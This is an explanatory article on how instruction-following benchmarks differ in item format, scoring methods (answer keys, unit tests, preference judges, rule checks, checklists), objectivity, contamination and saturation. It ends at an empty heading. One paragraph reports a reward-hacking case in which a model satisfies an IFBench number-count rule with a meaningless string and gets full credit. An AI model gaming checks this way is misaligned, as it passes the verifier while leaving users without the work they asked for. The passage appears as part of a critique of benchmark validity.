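# How instruction-following benchmarks differ in format, scoring and objectivity, and what they miss about complex instructions

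## Instructions, answer formats and ways of scoring

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks for it. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a method for scoring the responses, so that different models can take the same test. The benchmarks that people cite as evidence of instruction following have little in common. Some are exams with an answer key. Others run the code that a model writes, have a second model pick the better of two replies, or check a reply against a list of requirements one at a time.

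*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key. Two benchmarks can name the same phenomenon but use different tasks and metrics, as instruction-following benchmarks largely do.

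### What an instruction contains

An instruction is the whole request that a user gives to a model. He, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?*, divide it into a task description, which every instruction has, and input text, which is optional. Input text can be a document to work from or the earlier turns of a conversation. A constraint is one requirement that the response must meet. Here is an everyday instruction with four of them:

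> Write a notice telling the residents of our building that the water will be off for repairs. Use at most 80 words, format it as a bulleted list, say that the repairs will last from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on Tuesday, and keep the tone friendly.

The task is to write a notice. The constraints are a length, a format, a required fact and a tone. This instruction has no input text, but if the user pasted in the plumber's email and told the model to take the required times from it, the email would be input text.

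Researchers draw the line between task and constraint in different places. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), from which He and colleagues take their two-part division, has a separate field for constraints on the output, such as the three labels a model may choose from when it classifies how two sentences relate. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, counts more things as constraints. By its rules, a bare request for a short story about a detective solving a mystery has two constraints, one of format (a short story) and one of content (the detective). The water notice would then have six, since being a notice and being about the water would also count. A figure such as "five constraints per instruction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the constraints were counted.

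Papers also classify constraints differently. He and colleagues use three broad kinds: semantic, format and quantity. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses eight types, which are more useful for thinking about scoring because they group constraints by how a grader has to check them. In this scheme, the 80-word limit is numeric, the bulleted list is format, the hours on Tuesday are a component (a piece of information that must appear) and friendliness is style.

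A complex instruction is one with several constraints or tasks, or with long, noisy or multi-turn input. These sources of difficulty can occur separately. The request for the water notice has four constraints in about 50 words, while a forty-page contract followed by "summarise this" is very long but has almost no constraints.

### Closed-ended and open-ended items

A closed-ended item has a fixed set of right answers. An example is the question "On which day will the water be off?" with four days to choose from. Writing the water notice is open-ended, because many different notices would be acceptable.

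Closed-ended questions include more than multiple choice. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, which produces the GRE and TOEFL exams, distinguishes selected-response items, where the test taker picks from a list, from constructed-response items, where the test taker supplies the answer. Constructed-response items can also be closed-ended. For example, a test taker asked for the product of 17 and 24 has to supply the answer, but only 408 is right.

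Bean and colleagues found free responses in 46.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed, multiple choice in 40.0%, answers of a few words in 38.5%, and structured output such as JSON, a standard data format, in 21.1%. The figures add up to more than 100% because many benchmarks mix formats. Choosing between free responses and multiple choice is mostly a trade-off between realism and ease of scoring. Multiple choice is easier to score, but it rarely resembles what people use models for.

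### Five ways of scoring

A scorer with an answer key compares the response with a stored answer. The strictest method is exact match, which gives credit only when the two are identical, and accuracy is the share of items answered correctly. The F1 score gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the response's words that are in the key, with recall R, the share of the key's words that are in the response, as 2PR/(P + R). If the key is "Tuesday morning" and the model writes "on Tuesday", precision, recall and F1 are all one half. BLEU and ROUGE are related measures for longer texts that count the word sequences a response shares with a reference text. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact match for at least part of their scoring. A key is little help for the water notice, because a good notice worded differently from the reference would get a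 low BLEU score.

A program run scores a response by executing the model's code, or carrying out the actions it chose, and checking the result. The best-known example is HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which are small checks that a function returns the right value. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so this method scores an open-ended response by a fixed rule. It can't be used on the water notice itself, which has nothing to run, but it could be used on a script that emails the notice to every flat.

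A preference score records which of several responses a person or a model judge considers best. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's responses. Preference scores are usually holistic, ETS's term for scoring that gives a single verdict on overall quality. A judge comparing two water notices might prefer the warmer one even though its 95 words exceed the length limit, and the score would not show the violation.

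A rule check is a short program that looks for one property of the text, and a constraint it can check is called a verifiable constraint. The benchmark *LIFT* (2026) has rules for using the word "cards" three to six times, writing in Spanish and including at least one emoji. For the water notice, a program could count the words, look for bullet marks and search for "Tuesday", "9 a.m." and "1 p.m.", but no short program exists for checking whether the notice is friendly.

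A checklist turns the instruction into yes-or-no questions, one per requirement: Does the notice have at most 80 words? Is it a bulleted list? Does it give the day and the hours? Is the tone friendly? ETS calls this analytic scoring. Under the annotation guideline in *IF-CRITIC* (2025), human graders mark an item "Followed" only if the response satisfies it fully, and they ignore any requirement that is not on the list. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response has two grammatical sentences, but they contain words such as "near" and "tree". Separate items show that the response met two requirements but failed the one that made the task hard.

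Benchmarks commonly turn checklist results into a score in one of two ways. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. The task-level pass rate is the share of instructions for which the response meets every constraint. If each instruction asks for a notice and sets its length, format, facts and tone, a model that always gets the first three right but always sounds curt would have a constraint-level pass rate of 75% and a task-level pass rate of zero.

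Benchmarks can also combine these methods. A checklist specifies what to count, but not who or what answers each question. *LIFT* checks some constraints with deterministic code and the rest with a model judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) similarly uses programs to grade formatting, wording and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score constraints on meaning and business or legal requirements from 1 to 10. A single overall score can therefore depend partly on fixed rules and partly on a model's judgment.

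### Three questions about objectivity

People often praise a benchmark as "objective", using the word to cover several things at once. ETS defines objective scoring as a system in which a response gets the same score no matter who scores it, and adds that applying the scoring rule takes no judgement. It defines validity separately, as the extent to which scores suit a particular purpose. We can therefore ask of any score whether the same response always gets it, whether giving it requires judgement, and whether it measures what its users say it measures.

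Repeatability is the easiest to test. Lee and colleagues gave model judges the same responses and checklists five times, with the models' normal output randomness switched on. The most stable judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 without its reasoning mode, changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of constraints. The least stable, the small open model Llama 3.2 3B, did so on 35.4%. Switching the randomness off can remove much of that instability, but even then, harmless changes to the judge's prompt, such as reordering the checklist, altered between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts.

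A judge with fixed settings and a fixed prompt can be highly repeatable, but its scores still depend on judgement about what counts as friendly. Rule checks and answer keys need no judgement at the moment of scoring because somebody exercised it earlier. Whoever writes the rule decides once whether "9 a.m." counts as one word or two, and whether "nine o'clock" satisfies the search for the hour. Every notice then gets the same treatment, whether or not the decision was sensible. An objective metric is a score computed by such a fixed rule, so anyone who applies it to the same response gets the same result, even if the metric is not valid.

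A scoring rule can be repeatable without being valid. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) split each user input into a request and its constraints, and looked at responses to IFBench, a benchmark that uses programs to score only the constraints. One item required exactly five numbers in the response. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Three model judges gave that answer an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the substantive explanation the same model had given without the added constraint. The rule is perfectly repeatable and needs no judgement, but it passed a response that did not do what the user asked. However, the evidence against the rule came from judges, whose scores are less repeatable.

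A score can also be useful without being objective. If the residents of the building read the notice and disagree about whether it is friendly, their ratings are neither repeatable nor free of judgement, but they may be the best available measure of friendliness, since the tone was meant for them. *Large-Scale Writing Assessment Practices and the Influence of Objectivity*, a chapter on the history of writing tests in the United States, calls the connection between assessment and objectivity "neither necessary nor absolute".

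Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. ETS, by contrast, notes that scores can be "highly valid for one purpose and much less valid for another". Even with a correct answer key, an exam may be a good test of knowledge but a poor test of instruction following.

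Another source of confusion is that "objective" can describe the question as well as the score. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) records question type and evaluation method separately. It lists AgentBench, a test of models acting as agents, as having subjective questions evaluated by code.

### The 2023 comparison

In 2023 He and colleagues used several of these distinctions to argue that the field had no adequate test of complex instructions. They introduced their own benchmark, CELLO, and compared it with seven existing ones. C-Eval and AGIEval consist of exam questions, and KoLA tests world knowledge. WizardLM's test set contains instructions for evaluating the chat model of that name. ToolBench covers the use of software tools, AgentBench puts models into settings such as an operating system or a web shop, and HumanEval tests programming. Their table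 is reproduced here with its abbreviations written out; "preference" means that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did the evaluation.

| Benchmark | Focus | Average instruction length (words) | Format | Evaluation | Objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Knowledge | 110 | Closed-ended | Accuracy | Yes |
| AGIEval | Knowledge | 184 | Closed-ended | Exact match, F1 | Yes |
| KoLA (closed-ended part) | Knowledge | 310 | Closed-ended | Exact match, F1, accuracy | Yes |
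| KoLA (open-ended part) | Knowledge | 310 | Open-ended | BLEU, ROUGE | Yes |
| WizardLM's test set | Complex instruction | 62 | Open-ended | Preference | No |
| ToolBench (pass rate) | Planning | Not given | Open-ended | Pass rate | Yes |
| ToolBench (preference) | Planning | Not given | Open-ended | Preference | No |
| AgentBench | Decision making | Not given | Open-ended | Pass rate | Yes |
| HumanEval | Programming | Not given | Open-ended | Pass rate | Yes |
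| CELLO | Complex instruction | 676 | Open-ended | Four fine-grained metrics | Yes |

In the argument behind the table, He and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark systematically tested whether models can follow complex instructions. They argue that closed-ended tests do not resemble what people ask of models in practice, and that many other tests use short, simple instructions or cover one feature of complexity at a time. Preference scores from GPT-4 reflect that model's biases. Pass-or-fail scoring is so strict and coarse that smaller models all score near the bottom and cannot be told apart.

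That conclusion needs to be checked against the individual benchmarks, because the table alone is not enough to establish it. The "objective" column marks every fixed metric "yes" and every GPT-4 preference "no", so it reflects whether scoring is repeatable or relies on judgement, but not whether it is valid. The length column is incomplete, with no figure for three of the seven rival benchmarks. Length is also an uncertain guide to the number of constraints. CELLO's task descriptions average 256 words and its input texts 528, so much of its lead in length comes from the input texts rather than from added requirements.

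The seven other benchmarks also fall short in different ways. He and colleagues describe ToolBench and AgentBench as "containing complex instructions", but object that their pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse. KoLA's open-ended part fits the argument least well, because it combines open-ended tasks with fixed metrics that allow partial credit, and its instructions are the longest after CELLO's. The main reason to rule it out is that it tests knowledge.

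The table omits some closer rivals. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues discuss three earlier efforts to test constrained writing, but dismiss them as simplistic and narrow. One used rules about word counts and word positions, and another automatically built large numbers of instructions from five types of constraint. The criticism may be fair, but a reader who sees only the table would not know about these efforts.

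The largest qualification is in the "focus" column, which lists "complex instruction" for only one of the seven existing benchmarks, WizardLM's test set. The others test knowledge, planning, decision making or programming, as most of their creators stated. HumanEval, for example, is meant to measure whether generated code works, so its lack of instructions with a tone and a word limit is not a defect. The criticism applies to people who read such scores as evidence of instruction following in general.

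Almost every test requires some instruction following. Bean and colleagues treat it as a possible confounder, an unmeasured skill that affects the score for another skill. For example, a model can lose the mark for a correct exam answer if it writes a paragraph where the scoring program requires a single letter. A low score may then reflect either missing knowledge or a missed format, and the total does not show which.

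## Exams with an answer key, C-Eval and AGIEval

C-Eval and AGIEval, two of the benchmarks in the 2023 comparison, give language models exam questions written for people and count the right answers. KoLA, the comparison's third knowledge benchmark, scores its closed-ended questions in much the same way. C-Eval and AGIEval are meant to test knowledge and reasoning, so their scores can reflect instruction following only incidentally, through how a model has to answer.

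### What the exams contain

C-Eval, which Huang, Bai and colleagues introduced in *C-EVAL* (2023), has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese from 52 disciplines. The questions cover middle school, high school, college and professional qualifications, such as those for physicians and tax accountants. Each has four options and one correct answer. Huang and colleagues chose multiple choice because its metric is clearly defined and they considered the format a good proxy for advanced abilities. They left out middle-school Chinese, whose exam consists mostly of written responses.

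*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) has 8,062 questions in 20 tasks, some in Chinese and some in English. The questions come from exams such as the Gaokao (China's college entrance exam), the American SAT, the LSAT for law school applicants, Chinese law and civil service exams, and mathematics competitions.

Many of these exams also include questions that a person has to mark. Zhong and colleagues removed all of them, because scoring them consistently would have required human experts, and kept only multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. AGIEval can be scored objectively because it leaves those questions out. The GMAT, an exam for business school applicants, had a writing section when AGIEval appeared in 2023, but AGIEval takes only 254 algebra problems from the GMAT and the GRE combined. Essay questions were probably the closest these exams came to complex instructions,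 since they often set a topic, a length and a form.

### From prompt to score

In one C-Eval question on clinical medicine, a 65-year-old man has been in a coma for ten hours, and the model must use his blood-gas values to choose which of four treatments is not appropriate. The prompt begins with an instruction in Chinese to choose the correct answer to multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine. The question and its lettered options follow, and the prompt ends with "Answer:", which the model completes. The five-shot version includes five solved questions from the same subject before this one, and the zero-shot version includes none.

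The model may reply with "D" alone or with a paragraph containing it. A program extracts the letter using regular expressions, search patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. It compares the letter with the key, here D (high-concentration oxygen), and awards one point or none. C-Eval calculates accuracy for each subject and then averages the 52 results, so the 125 questions on middle-school geography carry as much weight as the 557 on college economics.

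AGIEval also uses accuracy for multiple choice. For fill-in-the-blank questions, which are all in mathematics, Zhong and colleagues name two metrics, exact match and F1, although they describe their own experiments as using exact match. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (P) and recall (R). Suppose the key is "−2 or 3", which counts as three words:

| Response | P | R | F1 | Exact match |
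|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −2 or 5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Exact match rejects the second response even though it is correct. F1 accepts it, but scores the last response higher than the third, even though both contain one right solution and only the last adds a wrong one. Both metrics are repeatable. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, avoids the problem in AGIEval's mathematics tasks by checking whether two answers are mathematically equivalent.

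### What the score says about instruction following

An exam question usually has only one constraint, which is to answer with one of the options. Longer questions don't add more constraints. AGIEval's questions from the Gaokao's Chinese paper average 935 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 40 for its competition mathematics questions, but the model still only has to answer them with a letter.

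A model can know the answer but fail to give it in a readable form, or give a wrong answer in the correct format. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the questions, guesses among four options on the rest, and writes a readable letter in a share f of its responses, whether or not it knows the answer. Its accuracy is then f × (k + (1 − k)/4). A model that knows 60% of the answers and always follows the format scores 70%, the same as one that knows 80% but follows the format about 82% of the time.

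ChatGLM-6B, a small Chinese chat model, scored 3.5% on C-Eval's advanced mathematics questions in the five-shot version, although guessing would give about 25%. It scored 23.1% when the examples included worked reasoning. A model that always gave a letter would be very unlikely to score as low as 3.5%, so the most likely explanation is that most of ChatGLM-6B's responses had no letter the scoring program could read. However, Huang and colleagues report that answer extraction worked in nearly all cases across their tests.

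Testers usually work around such failures. C-Eval's instructions recommend that when a model ignores the format, testers compare the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D and take the highest. This always produces a letter, so the model can no longer fail the one constraint in the prompt. Huang and colleagues also dropped zero-shot tests with written reasoning because the answers were often hard to extract. Zhong and colleagues found that ChatGPT had trouble keeping to the pattern of their examples in a chat, so they ran those tests through a different interface that continues a text. These choices are sensible for measuring knowledge, but they remove much of the evidence about instruction following.

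Strong models' exam scores contain little of that evidence to begin with. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 LSAT questions under three prompts: the bare question, a detailed method for solving it, and an instruction to respond with only the letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the three. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Because the letter-only constraint made so little difference, we can't use these scores to judge which of these models would handle ten constraints better.

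### Extracting the answer

The extraction rule is part of the metric, and different rules can extract different answers from the same response. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows this with a single output from a reasoning model. One rule extracted an answer from the model's preliminary reasoning but did not match the formatted answer at the end. Another rule, which takes the last letter in the response, returned a "C" that was a unit of measurement in the text of an option.

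An extraction rule can also work better for some models than for others. *ABCD* (2026) tested extraction on MMLU-Pro, an English exam benchmark with up to ten options per question. The main rule found an answer in over 95% of most models' outputs, but in only about 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models. When the main rule fails, the paper's procedure tries looser rules, and picks a random answer if the model gave none. On a question with ten options, a response with no answer would still earn a tenth of a point on average.

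Many testers now use a language model to identify the chosen answer in a response. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the scorer tries a series of regular expressions and then sends the response to GPT-4o-mini, whose reading takes priority. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which presents a European language model, compared regular expressions and a model judge with 1,200 human annotations and chose the judge for its evaluations. Finding a letter takes much less judgement than rating an essay, but the score no longer depends only on a fixed rule.

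### The order and wording of the options

If a model tends to pick the first option, its score depends on where the right answer appears. Early studies found large effects. One reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when the options were reordered, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026). Huang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on C-Eval. They ran three models on five random orderings of the options, and the variance in overall accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.7, a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

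A model's average score can stay almost the same while many of its individual results change. When Ku shuffled the options of the 1,037 LSAT questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning) missed 150 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 158 it had previously missed. Its accuracy rose by 0.8 points, although the result changed on 30% of the questions. Ku attributes this to randomness in the small model's answers rather than to a preference for certain positions. For each of the five strongest models, the result changed on about 3% of the questions or fewer.

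*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measures this kind of instability with a flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's choice changes when the options rotate through every position. If the choice doesn't change, the model's answer is either right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation, so accuracy can't differ between any two rotations by more than the flip rate. Reporting the flip rate next to accuracy would show how much rotating the options could change the accuracy.

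Reshuffling the options doesn't help when their wording gives away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, an older exam benchmark where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on 400 legal questions with the question text hidden and put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Averaged over the positions, their accuracy was within 2.2 points of their accuracy with the original order.

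AGIEval's results point to a similar problem. GPT-4 answered 88.8% of the SAT English questions correctly with the reading passage and 51.0% without it. Without the passage, it may have used clues in the questions and options, or the test may have been in its training data.

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple-choice scoring with answer matching. The model gets the question without the options and writes a free response, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as the answer in the key. They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a program can verify. They measured agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without options.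 Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model as the matcher. DeepSeek v3, a much larger model, reached 0.98 with the key but only 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it.

Answer matching changed the rankings of several models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, it also lowered scores by more than 20 points. But Chandak and colleagues had to discard over half of the questions, because many were too vague without their options or had several right answers. C-Eval's question about the man in a coma would be unusable for the same reason, since nobody can say which treatment is "not appropriate" without seeing the list. Answer matching improves the test of knowledge by accepting the right answer in any wording, but this removes the only constraint on format, which is a drawback for measuring instruction following.

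### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Exams are especially exposed because candidates share old papers online. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the risk for C-Eval by using mock exams and small local exams, mostly from PDF and Word files, and by keeping the answers to the 12,342 test questions private. Users submit their model's answers to a website, which returns the score. This protects C-Eval's answer file, but not the copies of the questions and answers that were already online. The risk is greater for AGIEval because it uses official exams, including LSAT questions from 1991 to 2016.

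Ku made a better check for memorisation by comparing scores on the 1,037 older LSAT questions with scores on 77 from the April 2025 test, which came after the training cutoff of all eight models. If the models had memorised the older questions, they should have done worse on the new ones. For each of the five strongest models, the two scores were within three points, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, answered all 77 new questions correctly. This is good evidence that memorisation does not explain these LSAT scores, but it is not direct evidence about C-Eval or the rest of AGIEval.

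*GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) applies the same idea to the Gaokao by using each year's new questions. The models it tested scored about as well on the last questions of an exam as on the first, although people find the last ones harder. So even when no questions have leaked, a model's exam score may not indicate the same abilities as a student's.

### Scores in 2026

When C-Eval appeared in 2023, GPT-4 led with 66.4% zero-shot. In November 2026, the highest score on LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page, which tracks published results, was 92.8%, reported by DeepSeek for R1-Zero, a model from early 2025. On AGIEval, GPT-4 averaged 56.4% zero-shot in 2023, compared with 67% for the average human candidate. The newest model on the leaderboard on AGIEval's project page is GPT-4o, from 2024, which scored 62.3% zero-shot and 69.0% with examples. Those two scores come from a revised version of the benchmark that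 corrected annotation errors and gave every multiple-choice question a single answer, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2023 figure.

Both exams are still easy to run, since EvalScope includes them. Neither list covers every score that laboratories publish, so the lack of newer models at the top is only weak evidence that they have stopped reporting these scores.

The LSAT shows more clearly how much room is left for improvement. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 80.6% on AGIEval's LSAT logical reasoning questions and 85.9% on its LSAT reading comprehension questions. In Ku's study, the five strongest models scored between 97.2% and 98.8% on the 1,037 older questions. These questions are saturated, because scores this close to the top barely separate the models, even on the reasoning that the exam was designed to test.

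## Tests that run the model's output, HumanEval and AgentBench

HumanEval and AgentBench, two more benchmarks from the 2023 comparison, score open-ended responses by running them. Their checks miss some of what a user might ask for, and AgentBench relies less on fixed rules than the comparison suggests.

### A HumanEval problem

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model a function signature, which states the function's name and inputs, and a docstring, which briefly describes what the function should do. In one problem from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the function takes a list of whole numbers, and the docstring asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. It includes three examples, such as the list 5, 8, 7, 1, which should produce 12. The model writes the rest of the function. A program then runs the function against unit tests that are not in the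 prompt and counts the problem as solved only if every test passes.

This docstring is a small instruction with several requirements. The model has to pick out the odd numbers, keep those in even positions and add them up, counting positions from zero as the programming language Python does. The description doesn't specify where counting starts, but the example shows it, since counting from one would give 1 instead of 12. The tests can cover all of these requirements because each one affects the number the function returns.

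These tests can't check requirements that don't affect the result. If a HumanEval docstring also asked for a comment on every line or a solution without loops, a function that ignored the request would still pass.

OpenAI's researchers trained a second model for the reverse task, writing a docstring for an existing function. They had no automatic way to score docstrings, so they graded 1,640 of them by hand. A common fault was omitting an important detail, such as the need to give an answer to two decimal places.

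Comparing programs with a reference solution would have been a poor substitute for running them. The researchers calculated BLEU scores, which measure textual similarity to a reference, for programs written by their model Codex, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably.

### Counting successes with pass@k

A language model can write a different program each time, so HumanEval scores depend on the number of attempts. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. To estimate it for one problem, testers generate n programs, where n is at least k, and count the c programs that pass. The estimate is

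1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates over all problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. Seven of the 10 fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives about 0.83, but OpenAI's researchers rejected it because it is biased.

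Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt (pass@1) and 72.3% with 100. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a user who requests a single response. The higher figure shows that the model can meet the requirements, but not that it usually does, and it applies to someone who can generate 100 programs and already has the tests to pick out a correct one.

### What more tests changed

HumanEval's tests can also miss requirements that do affect the result. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) discusses a problem that asks for the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates and in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The function passed all of HumanEval's tests, although its output could be unsorted.

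To catch such errors, Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each problem, ChatGPT generates about 30 inputs based on the reference solution. A program then makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. EvalPlus runs the model's function and the reference solution on the inputs, and fails the function if the outputs differ. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

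Nearly all of the 26 models they tested scored lower on HumanEval+. These are the four highest scorers, with one program per problem:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |

The ranking also changed. ChatGPT matched or beat the two CodeLlama models on the original tests but fell behind both on the new ones, though it trailed WizardCoder-CodeLlama by only two problems.

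The choice of tests mattered more than their number. A reduced version had about 16 tests per problem, including ones that had caught other models' errors, and it lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, almost as much as the full set did.

Liu, Xia and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the error. Some docstrings are too vague about unusual inputs, so a capable model can fail by interpreting the task differently from the person who wrote the tests.

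HumanEval and HumanEval+ are both objective, but GPT-4's scores on them differ by 12 points. Each score's validity depends on how well the tests cover what the docstring asks for.

### Saturation and contamination

By 2026, HumanEval could no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a benchmark that saturated quickly, with top models scoring nearly the same.

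HumanEval has only 164 problems, so small differences between models' scores are hard to interpret. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points. The standard error of a score s on n problems is about √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 1.7 points for a score of 95% on HumanEval. If we treat two models' scores as independent, they have to differ by almost 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and a model that scores 95% has only 5 points left to gain.

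Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as closed-ended ones, so having models write programs instead of answer multiple-choice questions does not seem to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated.

Saturation may also mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Mastery probably explains part of the saturation on short Python functions, but contamination may also contribute. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied Codex's training data, already held solutions to many existing exercises. They then published HumanEval and its reference solutions on GitHub, so models that later trained on public code may have seen the answers. *Response drift across frontier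 large language models* (2026) describes such exposure as a common limitation of automated benchmarks. Adding tests, as EvalPlus does, doesn't protect against contamination, because a memorised correct solution will pass all of them.

A high HumanEval score is also weak evidence that a model can follow longer instructions. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's researchers wrote docstrings that chained simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added step. At a factor of 2.5, four more steps would reduce a pass rate of 40% to about 1%. Codex dates from 2021, so these figures do not describe current models, but the experiment shows that running a model's code can measure how its performance changes as requirements are added. HumanEval does not vary the number of requirements in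 this controlled way.

### AgentBench's eight environments

AgentBench tests models as agents, which choose an action, see what happens and then choose again. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models on 1,091 tasks in eight environments:

| Environment | Example of a task | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Count the non-empty folders in a directory | Success rate |
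| Database | Find how many medals a country won | Success rate |
| Knowledge graph | Find storms that resemble a given hurricane and hit the same region | F1 |
| Card game | Beat a simple program with a team of four fish | Reward (70% win rate, 30% damage done) |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Explain a strange event by asking yes-or-no questions | Game progress |
| Household | Clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop | Success rate |
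| Web shopping | Buy a queen-size bedspread set in redwood for under $70 | Reward (match with the request) |
| Web browsing | Find a recent popular post in a forum and upvote it | Step success rate |

The 2023 comparison by He and colleagues lists AgentBench's metric as "pass rate", which fits only the three environments that use a success rate. The other five use metrics that can give partial credit.

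The methods of checking differ too. In the operating system environment, scripts inspect the agent's answer or the state of the system after the agent finishes. For database tasks that change a table, the scorer compares the new table with a correct version. In both cases, the agent can reach the right result by any method.

In the web browsing task, the agent works from saved copies of web pages and picks the button or field to use from lettered options. It gets credit for a step if its choice and its operation match what a person did when recording the task, so an agent that took a different route to the same goal would lose credit.

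### The puzzle host

The lateral thinking puzzles depend on a language model's judgement. In one puzzle's solution, people count the stairs in an abandoned building at night and discover the next day that it has none. According to AgentBench's appendix, the host is gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. It summarises each solution as a list of key points and answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant".

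The scoring system then turns the agent's questions and the host's answers into statements, and uses another prompt to check whether the statements contain all the information in a key point. Game progress is the share of key points the agent has reached by the end. One key point in the stairs puzzle is that a supernatural event occurred, and deciding whether a guess covers that takes judgement.

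Liu, Yu and colleagues compared the automatic system with human evaluation. They report that game progress, which they call objective, can match the level of human evaluation. On two secondary measures, the system was sometimes more lenient than people, especially towards open models. Even when the scores agree with people's, they depend on a model's reading rather than a fixed rule, so the "yes" for AgentBench in the comparison's "objective" column is wrong for this environment. The model acting as host was also one of the 27 contestants and had the third-highest puzzle score.

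To stop easy environments from dominating AgentBench's overall score, Liu, Yu and colleagues divide each environment's score by the average score of all 27 models on it, then average the eight results. The average was 3.5 for the puzzles and 30.7 for web shopping, so a point in the puzzles counts almost nine times as much as one in web shopping.

The weighting can decide which model appears better. Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B share a base model but differ in their later training. Vicuna scored 0.93 overall and Llama 2 scored 0.77, which Liu, Yu and colleagues present as evidence that Vicuna's higher-quality training data helped. But Vicuna scored 8.0 on the puzzles and Llama 2 scored zero. Without the puzzles, Llama 2 leads by 0.88 to 0.74 on the average of the other seven environments.

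### How the runs ended

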